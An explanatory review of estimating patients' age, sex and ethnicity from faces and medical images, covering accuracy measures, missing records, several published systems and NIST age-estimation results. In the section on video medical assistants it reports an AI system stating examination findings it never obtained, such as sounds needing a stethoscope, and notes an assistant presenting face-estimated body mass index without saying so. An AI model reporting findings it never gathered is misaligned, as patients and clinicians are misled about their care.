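# Inferring a patient's age, sex and ethnicity from images: accuracy, bias, privacy and effects on diagnosis

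## Why would a medical system guess a patient's age, sex or ethnicity?

Demographic inference from medical images means using a computer model to estimate a patient's age, sex or ethnicity from a face photograph, an X-ray, a scan or a tissue slide. Clinics normally get these facts by asking the patient or reading a document. Developers use inference when nobody has asked, when the patient cannot answer, or when these fields were removed from a dataset before they received it. An inferred value is a model's estimate, not something the patient reported or a clerk copied from an identity card.

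A user with a racing heart might ask a telehealth chat program whether it is safe to exercise. The program might see the user's face through a camera but have no date of birth. *GigaPevt* (Blinov, Egorov and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar prototype from the AI laboratory of the Russian bank Sber. The prototype runs the camera image through separate models for age, sex, ethnicity, pulse and body mass index, and puts readings from the camera into a language model's text prompt. When asked in a demonstration whether the user's heart rate was comfortable for exercise, it answered that 115 beats per minute was too high and recommended 60 to 100.

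That is the ordinary resting range for an adult. During exercise, the usual advice is to keep the pulse between 50% and 85% of the maximum heart rate, which is 220 minus age by a common rule of thumb. By that rule, a pulse of 115 on a treadmill is moderate for a 30-year-old (range 95 to 162) and close to the upper limit for an 80-year-old (70 to 119). The assistant cannot interpret its own measurement without an age, but it could ask for the age instead of guessing.

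### What the values do in clinical reasoning

Doctors use age, sex and, more contentiously, ethnicity at several points in medical decisions, including when they estimate how likely a disease is before any test (its prior probability). In *Prevention is better than cure*, Hryniewska, Czarnecki and colleagues (2023) trained a model to find abnormalities in a public set of chest X-rays, then checked its results by age group. When the model flagged an enlarged aorta, radiologists had also marked one in 74% of cases in patients aged 50 or over, but in only 13% of cases in younger patients. A doctor who has the wrong age for a patient will therefore trust such an alert far too much or far too little.

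A laboratory calls a result normal if it falls within a reference range. A haemoglobin level of 12.5 grams per decilitre counts as anaemia in a man but as normal in a woman who is not pregnant, because the World Health Organization sets the thresholds at 13 and 12.

Dosing rules often include an age cutoff. The US label for the blood thinner apixaban halves the dose for patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, if they meet at least two of three conditions: age 80 or over, weight of 60 kilograms or less, and raised creatinine, a marker of poor kidney function. A patient who meets only the weight condition therefore moves to the lower dose at 80.

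Some risk scores assign points for age and sex. CHA2DS2-VASc, which estimates stroke risk in atrial fibrillation, adds one point at age 65, a second at 75 and one for female sex, though a newer European version drops the point for sex.

Clinicians rely less on ethnicity than on age and sex when interpreting measurements. British guidance defines obesity as a body mass index of 27.5 or more for people of South Asian and several other backgrounds, compared with 30 or more for white people. Clinicians have been removing ethnicity from other calculations, such as the equation most US laboratories use to estimate kidney function, which included a multiplier for Black patients until it was revised in 2021.

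### What the words mean

Dosing labels and risk scores use chronological age, the time since birth. Biological age is an estimate of how much the body has aged, based on appearance or tissue. A model's estimate from an image may be closer to biological age. The *Report of the Medical Image De-Identification (MIDI) Task Group* (2023) warns that estimates, particularly from brain images, may differ significantly from chronological age in the elderly and in people with disease. Researchers study this difference, called the age gap (estimated age minus chronological age), as a sign of illness, but it also makes the estimate a less reliable substitute for a birth date.

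Sex refers to bodily traits such as chromosomes, reproductive organs and hormones. Gender refers to a person's identity and social role. Developers often use "gender" for a two-way label that a model assigns from appearance, though this label is strictly neither sex nor gender. Hospital records usually hold administrative sex, and the source of that entry varies. According to *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, patients reported their own sex in two of the large X-ray collections that researchers use most, while clinicians assigned it in a third. Some record systems add a sex parameter for clinical use, which specifies the sex-specific reference values that apply to a patient for a particular test. For a transgender man taking testosterone, the correct parameter can differ between a haemoglobin test and a pelvic scan.

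Race is a social category that people assign based on visible traits and descent. Ethnicity refers to shared culture, language or origin, and ancestry to where a person's forebears came from, which geneticists can estimate from DNA. In practice, race and ethnicity are often combined. *Decreasing missingness in race and ethnicity data by inclusion of preferred language* explains that the US government's 2024 standard merges them into one variable with seven minimum categories, including Hispanic or Latino and a new category for Middle Eastern and North African. Most studies check their estimates against self-reported race or ethnicity, although about 6% of people gave different answers in the 2000 and 2010 US censuses.

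### How to read the accuracy figures

Developers usually summarise an age estimator's accuracy by its mean absolute error (MAE), the average number of years by which its estimates are too high or too low. Blinov and colleagues report an MAE of 5.74 years for faces. The chest X-ray model in *Using Deep Neural Networks for Predicting Age and Sex* reached 2.1 years in healthy adults. An average can hide large individual errors, so the spread matters too. Kawauchi, Hirata and colleagues (2019), in *A convolutional neural network-based system to prevent patient misidentification in FDG-PET examinations*, estimated age from PET scans, which show where the body takes up a radioactive sugar. Their estimates were within five years for 83% of patients and within ten for 97%.

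The common measure for a two-way label such as sex is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the model gives a higher "male" score to a randomly chosen man than to a randomly chosen woman. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The chest X-ray model scored above 0.99. AUROC measures only ranking, so it doesn't show where a developer sets the cut-off or how many people the model then misclassifies.

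A doctor using a model's guess needs to know its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people assigned to a group who belong to it. PPV depends on how common the group is. Suppose a model recognises 90% of a group's members and excludes 90% of everyone else. If the group makes up half of 1,000 patients, the model assigns 450 members and 50 non-members to it, and the PPV is 90%. If the group makes up 5%, the model assigns 45 members and 95 non-members to it, and the PPV drops to 32%.

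A method can be accurate overall and still be wrong about most of the people it places in a particular group. In *Handling Missing Race and Ethnicity in an EHR-Based Study*, Li, Mosaddegh and colleagues (2026) predicted children's race from insurance, age, sex and neighbourhood data, without images. Their best methods were right 84% of the time, but with every method, at most one in eight of the children labelled "Other" belonged in that group.

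### How often the values are missing, and why

Unidentified emergency patients are the most dramatic case, but they are rare. Misra, Cabeceiras and colleagues (2026), in *Prehospital Facial Recognition Technology*, cite earlier studies that put them at 0.14% to 0.54% of emergency visits in North America, or between 178,000 and 689,000 US patients in 2018. Their own trial tested facial recognition, which looks up who a patient is. Acar and Tekin (2024), in *The problem of unconscious and unidentified patients in emergency department admissions*, counted 1,324 among roughly 1.8 million visits to a Turkish hospital over three years, or about 0.07%, but they included only people who arrived by ambulance with altered consciousness. Road accidents, assaults, drugs and seizures were common causes, and 1,048 of the patients were foreign nationals.

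*Unidentified women in emergency services* (Sousa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reports on the files of 58 women who arrived at a Brazilian trauma centre without documents. Staff had recorded an age for 24 of them. All 58 files listed race, and somebody other than the patient had supplied it every time. Thirty-six women remained unidentified to the end of their care, but 13 of them had given their own details and lacked only a document to prove them, so an unidentified patient may still be able to state her age.

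Gaps in ordinary health records are far more numerous. In *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information*, Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026) linked the records of 5.86 million US primary care patients to census data. Race and ethnicity were missing for 19.3% of patients, and for another 8.0% the two sources did not match. They attribute the mismatches to intake forms that lack the option a patient would choose, receptionists and clinicians who fill in the answer themselves, and people whose identification changes over time.

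*Using classification and regression trees (CART) to investigate unknown ethnicity records* (Dean and Ruddle, 2026) found no usable ethnicity in 14.91% of 24 million emergency records in England. About half of those were coded to show that the patient had declined to answer. Another 5.67% of all records were coded to show that the patient had not been asked or could not reply, and 1.50% were blank. The treatment site predicted missing ethnicity better than any patient characteristic did. Ethnicity was missing more often for patients with minor conditions (19%) than for those who needed very urgent care (11%), so most patients without a recorded ethnicity could presumably have answered a question about it. However, the count excludes records without a patient number, which probably include many unidentified patients.

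Patient details are even less complete in public image collections. Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness*, reviewed 458 competition tasks and found age information for only 26%. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 192 datasets used to validate commercial eye-image software, and lists age for 52%, sex for 51% and ethnicity for 21%. In the chest X-ray set that Hryniewska and colleagues examined, only a quarter of images had a plausible age. Many had an age of zero, and at least one patient's age was recorded as 238.

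Patient details are missing from image datasets partly through carelessness and partly by choice. Publishers remove identifying details to protect patients. *Structuring Variability in Human Gait Datasets*, a 2026 review of recordings of people walking, recommends that dataset publishers distinguish between data that nobody collected, data they withheld, and data they left out on ethical grounds. Hospital routine also causes gaps. One large Boston X-ray collection lacks race for about 100,000 images because staff collected it only for patients admitted to intensive care.

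Even when a field is filled in, it may be wrong. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites a comparison with self-report in which health records correctly identified only 70.9% of Black patients. In *A pipeline to further enhance quality, integrity and reusability*, Breger, Selby and colleagues (2023) found that a hospital had entered invalid codes for sex in a UK database of COVID-19 chest images. Their corrections raised the number of women from 1,162 to 2,064. The alternative to an estimate is therefore an imperfect record, which somewhat strengthens the case for inference but also means that many estimators learn from faulty labels.

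### What people use inferred values for

Filling in missing information about a single patient, as in the telehealth case, is the use most vulnerable to errors, because a wrong guess affects that patient's care and cannot average out across many patients.

Hospitals could also compare an estimate with the patient's record to catch a scan filed under the wrong name. Kawauchi and colleagues proposed an alert for when the sex predicted from a PET scan differs from the sex on file, and their model was right for 99.6% of patients. Misfiling is rarer than the model's errors, though. *Patient Re-Identification Based on Deep Metric Learning in Trunk Computed Tomography Images* cites an average of 0.075% of radiographs at one hospital. If the same rate held for PET, 100,000 scans would include 75 misfiled ones. About half of those would belong to someone of the other sex, so the alert would catch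 about 37 and raise around 400 false alarms. Accuracy fell to about 95% on scans from a machine absent from the training data, which implies about 5,000 false alarms. Checking a wristband takes little effort, so the alert may still be worthwhile, particularly if age and weight were added. It would do little to distinguish the two men described in *Misidentifying the Unidentified* (Janowak and Janowak, 2019), who were of similar age and arrived at the same emergency department together, both after falls.

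Researchers infer these traits to fill gaps in datasets. For *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026), Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues pooled 1.1 million public skin images and trained models on the labelled ones to predict age, sex, skin type and origin for the rest. This raised the share of images with a skin-type label by 97 percentage points, so nearly all of those labels are estimates.

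The same collection was used to audit bias, which means checking whether some groups are scarce in the data or whether a model fails them more often. Auditors need group labels for this, and *Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) observes that legal, ethical and practical constraints often make them unavailable. Gröger and colleagues found that the two darkest of six skin types made up 5.8% of images, against 43.8% of dermatology patients worldwide. Estimating a total like this is much easier than telling a doctor about one patient, because random errors partly cancel. A consistent error towards lighter skin would not cancel, but it would have to be enormous to produce a gap of that size. Five dermatologists who labelled 150 of the cases also agreed with the estimating model more than with one another.

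### Where error enters

When a separate estimator supplies a value that another component then uses, the arrangement is explicit inference, and it has four links:

image → estimator → inferred value → diagnostic model

(A diagnostic model can also pick up demographic information from the image without anyone asking it to, which is implicit inference.)

The face on the camera may not be the patient's. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), a study of real conversations in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, classed only 46% to 64% of health conversations as about the user's own health. The rest were about a dependant or someone else, or were unclear. If a parent asks about a feverish toddler, the assistant could mistake the parent's age for the child's and be wrong by thirty years, however accurately it estimates age from a face.

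Errors in the training data also affect the estimator's results. To improve results for the very young and the old, Blinov and colleagues added a collection of photographs labelled only with age ranges. They labelled everyone in the 60-to-100 range as 80. This is a problem for a dose that changes at 80, because the label doesn't separate patients below that age from those above it.

Problems in passing the estimate to the diagnostic model are easier to overlook. An estimator may produce "58, probably between 50 and 66", but an age field holds only the 58. Once entered, the estimate can't be distinguished from a documented age, so the diagnostic model applies its cut-offs as if the number were certain. Filling in the blank may also discard information. In the UK COVID-19 data, Breger and colleagues found that 10% of patients whose history of high blood pressure was marked "unknown" had needed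 a breathing tube, compared with 3% of those whose entry was empty.

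## How do existing systems obtain the values and pass them on?

GigaPevt, the Sber assistant that answered the question about exercise, is the published system closest to this chain. Its developers describe it in a short demonstration paper, but they name every component, so a reader can trace a value from the camera to the answer.

### From camera to prompt: GigaPevt

Blinov and colleagues split the work between a program on the user's device and a server. The program finds the face in the video with MediaPipe, a free vision library from Google. The cropped face then goes to a set of separate models.

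One of these recognises the user by turning the face into a list of numbers and looking for the nearest match among the lists stored for known users. In a test on 426 photographs of 104 people, it was right 98.19% of the time. An assistant that recognises a returning user could look up a birth date the user once typed in, so it would not need to estimate age from the face.

The model for age, sex and ethnicity is a MobileNet, a type of neural network small enough to run on a phone. Blinov and colleagues started from a version trained to tell people apart using VGGFace2, a large collection of photographs of public figures. That collection has few very young or very old faces, so the age estimates for both groups were unreliable. The developers therefore added the 15,000 photographs in the Adience collection, which is the source of the people aged 60 to 100 who were all labelled as 80. For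 ethnicity, they used part of UTKFace, a set of labelled face photographs, and gave more weight to the rarer groups in training.

They report an average age error of 5.74 years and accuracies of 93.79% for sex (which they call gender) and 87.6% for ethnicity. The age error is 0.7 years smaller than that of DEX, an older method built on a much larger network, and the accuracy for sex is 2.7 points higher. The model still gets sex wrong for about one person in sixteen and ethnicity wrong for about one in eight. If the two errors were independent, about 18% of users would have at least one of these values wrong. The results include only one figure for each trait, so it is unclear whether the extra photographs fixed the problem with children and old people.

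The program also uses a model to estimate body mass index from the face. The model was trained on Reddit photographs with known body mass index values and on a research collection. Its mean squared error of 4 corresponds to a typical error of about two points. The pulse reading is closer to a real measurement, because each heartbeat slightly changes the colour of the skin and the program tracks this change on the cheeks, nose and forehead.

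The server then writes a prompt for GigaChat Pro, Sber's language model. The prompt contains, in order, the role the model should play, visual information about the person and recommendations for the answer. Blinov and colleagues give pulse, body mass index, "etc." as examples of visual information. The information may also include age, sex and ethnicity, but they don't say so.

Their sample answers suggest that age, at least, made no difference. When they asked GigaChat the heart-rate question without any camera readings, it said the answer depended on the user's age and fitness and gave the usual range for exercise. With the camera readings, the assistant quoted the user's pulse but left out age and recommended the resting range, which made the answer more specific but less correct.

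Another sample shows how little the user learns about where a value came from. When asked whether the user was obese, GigaPevt answered no, because the user's body mass index was in the normal range. The answer didn't mention that a model had estimated the index from a face and that nobody had weighed or measured the user. GigaChat on its own had answered that it would need the user's weight and height.

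The language model may have no more information about the value than the user does, because the prompt, as Blinov and colleagues describe it, includes the value but not its source or margin of error. No clinician takes part in the conversation. The developers plan to connect the assistant to patients' electronic health records, which could let it use recorded ages instead of estimates. But if the assistant could also write to the record, an estimate could be saved there as the patient's recorded age.

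### What GigaPevt's 1.18-point gain measures

The paper's abstract presents a 1.18% improvement in question answering as an advantage of combining a language model with specialised medical models. The test consisted of 512 written medical questions in Russian, each with two possible answers, so the improvement is not evidence that the camera helps. GigaPevt got 93.36% right, six more questions than GigaChat alone, which got 92.18%. Human respondents got 92.97%.

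These questions included no facial images, pulse readings or real patients. Blinov and colleagues credit the gain to retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a database for relevant text and adds it to the prompt. They also tested whether the system could tell if one medical statement follows from another. The gain on that test was 0.38 points, and the system still scored far below people, at 71.59% against 85.67%.

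Blinov and colleagues report no experiment that shows whether inferred demographics improve the model's advice, make it worse or have no effect. To find out, a developer would have to ask the model the same patients' questions with no age, with the estimated age and with the true age, and compare the answers.

### MeFEm and the case for reading faces

Borets and Botman (2026), from the same laboratory, made a more general argument for estimating demographics from faces. *MeFEm* describes their model, which turns a face photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the image and can be used as input to other programs. They trained it on 6.4 million unlabelled face images. In each training step, the model received only a horizontal or vertical strip of the image and had to predict a summary of the hidden parts. They then trained a small additional network on the embeddings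 for each task, such as estimating body mass index.

The intended use is medical screening, but few public collections of faces come with diagnoses. Borets and Botman therefore test what they call "a critical prerequisite", accurately estimating body measurements and demographics. They justify this by noting that public datasets for age, sex and ethnicity let them compare their model with others, and that these traits correlate strongly with illness and death.

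Public datasets make age estimation a convenient test, which is a fair reason to run it but not a reason to think it predicts success at screening. Age is linked to illness, so it is useful to know a patient's age, but a clinic can usually find that out by asking. It is also unclear whether a program has to estimate age before it can screen for illness. A program could detect jaundice from yellow eyes without estimating the patient's age.

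Borets and Botman's medical results are weak. They report r², where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone. The model scored below zero for cholesterol and diastolic blood pressure, at most 0.14 for systolic pressure and at most 0.26 for haemoglobin. The haemoglobin score may partly reflect sex, because men have more haemoglobin on average, so a model that recognises men can score above zero without detecting anaemia. Borets and Botman call the haemoglobin and systolic results grounds for "cautious optimism" and expect that a single photograph will not be enough to measure such values directly.

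The demographic results are harder to interpret because it is unclear what the model was predicting. On FairFace, a collection of faces balanced by race, the best version was right about 57% of the time for both white and non-white people. The text describes the task as predicting gender within ten-year age bands, but the results table labels it age. Age is more likely, because 57% would be barely better than chance for gender. If so, the model put more than four in ten people in the wrong age band.

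Borets and Botman's average error for body mass index was 3.45 points, clearly larger than GigaPevt's. They tested on about 13,300 images pooled from three sources, because models that do well on one small collection often do much worse on another. The larger error is probably closer to what a user at home would get. It is more than half the width of the normal range of 18.5 to 25, so an estimate in the middle of that range is only weak evidence that someone is not overweight.

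An embedding also makes disclosure harder. A developer could label the age that GigaPevt's model produces as "estimated", but MeFEm's embedding has no age field to label. A diagnostic program built on that embedding would receive information about age and sex mixed with other information about the face, and its developer would need special tests to find out whether the program was using the age and sex information.

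### Skinmap: filling in research labels

Researchers who need to complete a dataset instead convert embeddings into named values. Gröger and colleagues did this to fill the gaps in Skinmap, their atlas of skin images from 29 public datasets. They ran every image through eleven neural networks, combined the outputs and reduced them to 1,024 numbers per image.

They then trained a linear probe for each missing attribute. A linear probe is a simple model that multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results. For age, the software chose the weights that best reproduced the recorded ages, then applied them to the images with no recorded age. Other probes similarly estimated sex, skin type, place of origin and body region. On average, the share of images with a value for an attribute rose by 50.7 percentage points.

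The embeddings already contained some demographic information by design. Eight of the eleven networks were trained on images with captions, which included whatever the original datasets recorded, such as "male, aged 60-69".

Gröger and colleagues tested the probes on held-back images from the atlas and on two collections that they had kept entirely out of the earlier training. One contains 2,298 smartphone photographs from Brazil. The other contains 656 images from Stanford, which they used to test the probes on broad skin-type groups.

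| Attribute | Measure | Held-back atlas images | Outside collection | Random guessing (atlas / outside) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | R² | 0.74 | 0.40 (Brazil) | below 0 / below 0 |
| Sex | F1 | 0.92 | 0.77 (Brazil) | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| Skin type, six levels | F1 | 0.57 | 0.29 (Brazil) | 0.17 / 0.20 |
| Skin type, broad groups | F1 | 0.75 | 0.76 (Stanford) | 0.34 / 0.38 |
| Body region | F1 | 0.66 | 0.42 (Brazil) | 0.09 / 0.08 |
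| Place of origin | F1 | 0.86 | no result | 0.06 / no result |

F1 combines the share of a category's members that the probe finds with the share of the probe's assignments to that category that are correct. The figures average F1 over all categories, so a rare skin type counts as much as a common one.

Most of the results drop sharply on the Brazilian photographs, where the six-level skin-type estimates are only modestly better than chance. For age, if the patients' ages had a standard deviation of 15 years, an R² of 0.74 would mean a typical error of about 8 years, and an R² of 0.40 would mean about 12. Guessing the average age for every patient would give a typical error of 15 years.

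The broad skin groups are much more reliable, and the audit's main finding, the shortage of dark skin, depends only on them. Most mistakes also confuse neighbouring skin types. Such mistakes matter less for an audit that counts the two darkest types together than for a doctor who wants to know one patient's skin type.

As a further check, Gröger and colleagues compared the labelled images with the completed atlas and found similar proportions in both. Children, for example, made up 2.8% of the images with a recorded age and 3.0% of the completed atlas. They take this as confirmation that the probes add no bias, but a model that learns from a collection with few children will tend to predict few children elsewhere, so the results on outside collections are a better test.

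The paper reports the share of labelled images before and after estimation, so its readers can see how much of the data is estimated. Users of the accompanying website may not be able to see this. A doctor can upload a picture there, retrieve similar cases with their recorded diagnoses and filter them by skin type, but the description of the website doesn't mention any mark distinguishing estimated skin types from the original labels. If someone later trained a diagnostic model on the completed labels, nothing in those labels would separate the estimates from the originals.

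### Checking a scan against the record

A wrong-patient alert is a safer use of an estimate, because the software compares the estimate with the record and doesn't replace anything. Kawauchi and colleagues developed the model for their proposed alert on scans from 6,462 patients at a Japanese university hospital. Their software converts each three-dimensional PET scan into flat pictures from 19 or 36 angles, depending on the scanner. A small neural network labels each picture male or female, and the software uses the majority label.

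The vote raised the network's accuracy from 98.2% for single pictures to 99.6% for patients. A larger network reached 99.9% but needed about eight hours of training instead of five minutes. These figures come from a mix of the two scanners in the study, so they don't apply to an unfamiliar machine.

The researchers also covered parts of the body and repeated the training to see what the network relied on. With the pelvis covered, it was right for 86% of men but only 57% of women. This could be a weakness in a cancer clinic, and Kawauchi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how a pelvic tumour would affect the result. They also looked at two patients the network had misclassified, a very slender man and a relatively obese woman with head and neck cancer, which is more common in men. They suspect that the woman's build and disease may both have contributed to the error.

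Staff who received the alert would know of a mismatch and could check the patient's identity. The estimate wouldn't enter the record or reach a diagnostic model. Showing staff the vote count would also help, since a result of ten pictures to nine deserves less trust than a unanimous one.

Kawauchi and colleagues built and tested the prediction but only proposed the alert. They didn't connect the prediction to a hospital's records or try it on deliberately swapped scans. They also estimated weight to within five kilograms for 96.1% of patients, which could help catch a swap between two people of the same sex and similar age.

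### Models that watch the patient

The newest medical assistants may not need a separate estimator, because the model that talks to the patient also receives the video. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a video version of AMIE, Google's experimental medical assistant. This version consists of three agents that run side by side, each a Gemini model with its own instructions.

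The Talker Agent talks with the patient. To reply quickly, it processes only the last five seconds of video, along with the full dialogue and the latest notes from the other two agents. The Planner Agent keeps a summary of the symptoms, a list of possible diagnoses, a treatment plan and a set of goals, such as finding out when a pain began. The Perception Agent examines a longer stretch of video and sound and keeps a running list of what it detects. If a patient coughs at the start of the call, the cough stays on the list so the other agents can use it later.

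The Perception Agent records signs that matter clinically. The developers catalogued such signs for video calls, including visible distress, sweating, slurred speech, tremor, an uneven face, laboured breathing, rashes and wincing. Age, sex and ethnicity are not in the catalogue, and the paper describes no component that estimates them. Skin tone appears only as a caution, because it affects how well a camera shows pallor and other colour changes.

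The agents could still form an impression of these traits, since a model that can spot a drooping eyelid can presumably also tell that a patient looks about seventy. Nagda and colleagues don't discuss whether the agents should use such an impression, ignore it or check it with the patient.

The evaluation wasn't designed to test whether the assistant asks for a patient's age or guesses it. Fifteen actors played patients in 100 scenarios, and experienced doctors graded the consultations. In the published example, a 38-year-old woman has stomach pain. The marking scheme gives points for asking about the onset of the pain, her medicines and her family history, but none for asking or confirming her age, so an assistant that guessed her age would score the same as one that asked.

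The actors' appearance could also have been misleading. They matched the sex of the patients they played, but most were fairly young, and the developers say it was hard to represent illnesses that mainly affect old people. If a 40-year-old actor plays a 70-year-old patient, an assistant that judges age from appearance will be wrong by decades.

Seeing the patient made little difference to the diagnosis in this study. AMIE's first choice was correct in 91% of cases with video and 90% with text alone, compared with 77% for primary care doctors on video. Video did help AMIE observe and examine the patient, raising its score for this from 41% to 74%. The developers did not design the scenarios to be impossible to diagnose by text, so the result might differ in cases where appearance is decisive. The study provides no evidence that a patient's apparent age or sex improves a diagnosis.

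The Perception Agent's notes are also uneven. In automated tests on short clips, adding the agent to the Talker raised the average score from 42% to 58%, but the complete system scored only 24% on tremor, 29% on mood and 3% on nystagmus, a rapid flickering of the eyes.

AMIE is better than GigaPevt at showing a clinician what came from the camera. After each consultation it fills in a questionnaire about which sights and sounds it noticed and how they affected its reasoning, but the patient learns only what the Talker mentions. The catalogue also rates how well a video call can show each sign. The developers expect the assistant to state its uncertainty about a sign that is only moderately visible, and not to claim to have assessed one that video can't show. These rules would be sensible for an estimated age too, although the catalogue doesn't cover one.

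An earlier Google system shows that such rules can be hard to enforce. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) tested AI co-clinician, which has a Talker and a Planner but no separate agent for perception. The system had no access to health records during the tests, so it could get information about a patient only from the conversation or the camera. Ten resident doctors played the patients in 20 scenarios.

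The researchers reviewed the recordings and found that the system sometimes reported examination results it had never obtained, including sounds that a doctor would need a stethoscope to hear. In a case of pancreatitis, it inferred that the patient had rebound tenderness (pain when pressure on the belly is released) without asking the questions needed to confirm it. Shah and colleagues call this "contextual completion", in which the model fills in details that would be expected in such a case and presents them as findings.

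A plausible age or sex could enter a consultation in the same way. With a separate estimator, a developer can at least label the value as an estimate before passing it on. When a single model both estimates the value and uses it, the developer has no chance to add that label and has to rely on the model's output to indicate that the value is a guess.

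## How accurate are estimates from a photograph of the face, and for which groups are they worse?

The best programs now estimate an adult's age from a clear, front-facing photograph with an average error of about two to four years. Good classifiers match the labelled sex for about 97% of people. Ethnicity estimates are much less reliable. Accuracy on all three varies widely with the program, the picture and the person in it.

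### How a face estimator works

An estimator first runs a detector to find the face in the picture. Most programs then align the face, turning and resizing it so that the eyes fall in about the same place, and crop out most of the background. Small choices at this stage affect the result. TimmaJ, a developer who published three free models with test results in *Age, Gender and Race Prediction from Faces*, found that reducing the margin around the face from 35% to 25% of the face's size lowered accuracy on race by 2.8 percentage points.

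The crop then goes through a neural network, whose earlier layers turn the pixels into an embedding and whose last layer turns the embedding into an answer. Developers can use the same earlier layers for every trait and add a separate last layer for each, or train a separate network for each trait, as TimmaJ did. During training, the software compares the network's answers with the labels on thousands of photographs and adjusts the network to reduce its errors.

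For sex and ethnicity, the network outputs a probability for each category, and the program reports the most likely one. For age, developers use either regression or age bins. In regression, the network outputs a single number, and training usually penalises the square of the error. With age bins, the network outputs a probability for each age or age range, and the program can calculate an average age weighted by those probabilities. DEX, the older method that GigaPevt's developers used for comparison, has 101 bins, one for each year from 0 to 100.

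Age labels in training data are often less precise than the ages a network outputs. Most of TimmaJ's 116,504 photographs came from FairFace, which gives age only in nine bands. The developer assigned each person a random age within their band so that the network wouldn't learn to output only nine values. A network still can't learn from these labels to tell a 31-year-old from a 38-year-old.

Uneven training data can pull age estimates for the very old and the very young towards the middle. Suppose some 75-year-olds and some 85-year-olds look alike, and the training set has four of these 75-year-olds for every 85-year-old. The single estimate with the smallest average squared error is their mean age, 77, which is two years too high for the younger people and eight years too low for the older ones. With equal numbers of each, the estimate would be 80. Young children's ages can be overestimated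 for the same reason, because nearly everyone else in the training set is older.

The pull is weaker where neighbouring ages look different, as they do in infancy. It also depends on the collection. TimmaJ's largest age errors fell between 35 and 64, and the developer describes the results at both ends of the age range as accurate.

### The US government's test

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs an open test of software that estimates age from photographs. Developers submit finished programs and never see the test photographs. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) describe the test in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, which they updated with new results until August 2025.

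The photographs come from four US government collections and number about 11.5 million. The largest collection has 6.2 million visa photographs of people aged 0 to 99, taken at consulates in Mexico. The others contain 2.7 million webcam pictures from border crossings, 1.5 million arrest photographs and 1.1 million portraits from immigration offices. The arrest photographs include the year of birth, and the other three collections include the full date. NIST therefore compares estimates with chronological age or a close approximation.

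When NIST first ran such a test in 2014, the best program had an average error of 4.3 years on the visa photographs and came within five years of the true age for 67% of people. The lowest average error on the same photographs fell to 3.1 years in the first round of the new test, in 2024, and to 2.58 years by August 2025. The leading program in 2025, from the company Regula, was within 1.9 years for half of the photographs.

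Nine of the 33 newer programs had a larger average error than the 2014 winner, and the worst was off by 6.5 years on average. Even the newer program that beat the winner most often was more accurate on only about two-thirds of the photographs, so a program with a smaller average error can easily give a less accurate estimate for a particular person.

NIST has kept adding programs during 2026. The trade site Biometric Update reported in *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* that errors and differences between groups were both shrinking among the entries in the May round. For example, the company Innovatrics brought its average error for East African men and women below 3.5 years.

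The chief executive of the British company Yoti cited an average error of 1.71 years in estimating age, from NIST's January results. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance* shows that this figure came from favourable conditions. It was measured on arrest photographs of white men aged 18 to 30, with 120 to 199 pixels between the pupils. The border photographs average 38 pixels between the pupils (NIST, 2026).

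Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, adds that the programs' ranking depends on which ages matter most, the population and the image resolution. A hospital therefore couldn't simply buy the top program on NIST's list.

### Errors by age, sex and picture quality

The differences are clearest in the results for individual programs. In August 2025, Regula and Cognitec had two of the lowest errors on the visa photographs, and Youverse had one of the highest. The figures below, from Hanaoka and colleagues, are average errors in years.

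| Program | Photographs | Women 18–30 | Men 18–30 | Women 31–50 | Men 31–50 | Women 51–80 | Men 51–80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regula | Immigration office | 2.6 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Regula | Border webcam | 3.1 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Cognitec | Immigration office | 3.0 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Cognitec | Border webcam | 3.2 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
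| Youverse | Immigration office | 3.7 | 3.3 | 7.3 | 4.8 | 12.3 | 9.7 |
| Youverse | Border webcam | 5.1 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 5.6 | 16.0 | 11.0 |

Most programs do worse on older people. Hanaoka and colleagues point out that the older people are, the more their faces vary in how much they have aged. They also suggest that some companies concentrate on young customers, since their main business is checking whether someone is old enough to buy alcohol or open a website. That would explain Youverse's results, which are respectable for people under 30 but very poor for women over 50. But on the immigration photographs, a program from the company Incode was slightly more accurate for older women, with an average error of 3.1 years for those aged 51 to 80 and 3.4 years for those aged 18 to 30.

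Many hospital patients are in that oldest group, and an error of four years can put a patient on the wrong side of a clinical age cut-off. If a program was off by four years on average, and its errors followed a bell curve centred on the true age, it would estimate about a third of 78-year-olds to be 80 or over.

Age estimates usually have larger errors for women than for men. NIST found this in nearly all its first-round results, as it had in 2014, and doesn't know the cause. The later results include a few exceptions. For example, on arrest photographs of people over 50, Regula's error was 3.5 years for women and 3.7 for men.

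Age estimates are off by fewer years for children than for adults. The most accurate program in NIST's first round was off by about four months for babies under one, compared with 3.5 years for 30-year-olds, though all the children's photographs came from Mexico. Teenagers' ages are harder to estimate. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) cites the British communications regulator Ofcom, which considers current methods reasonably good at telling adults from under-18s but says that far fewer can tell a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old. A small error also matters more in a child, because two years can separate a toddler from a child about to start school but make little difference to the care of most 40-year-olds.

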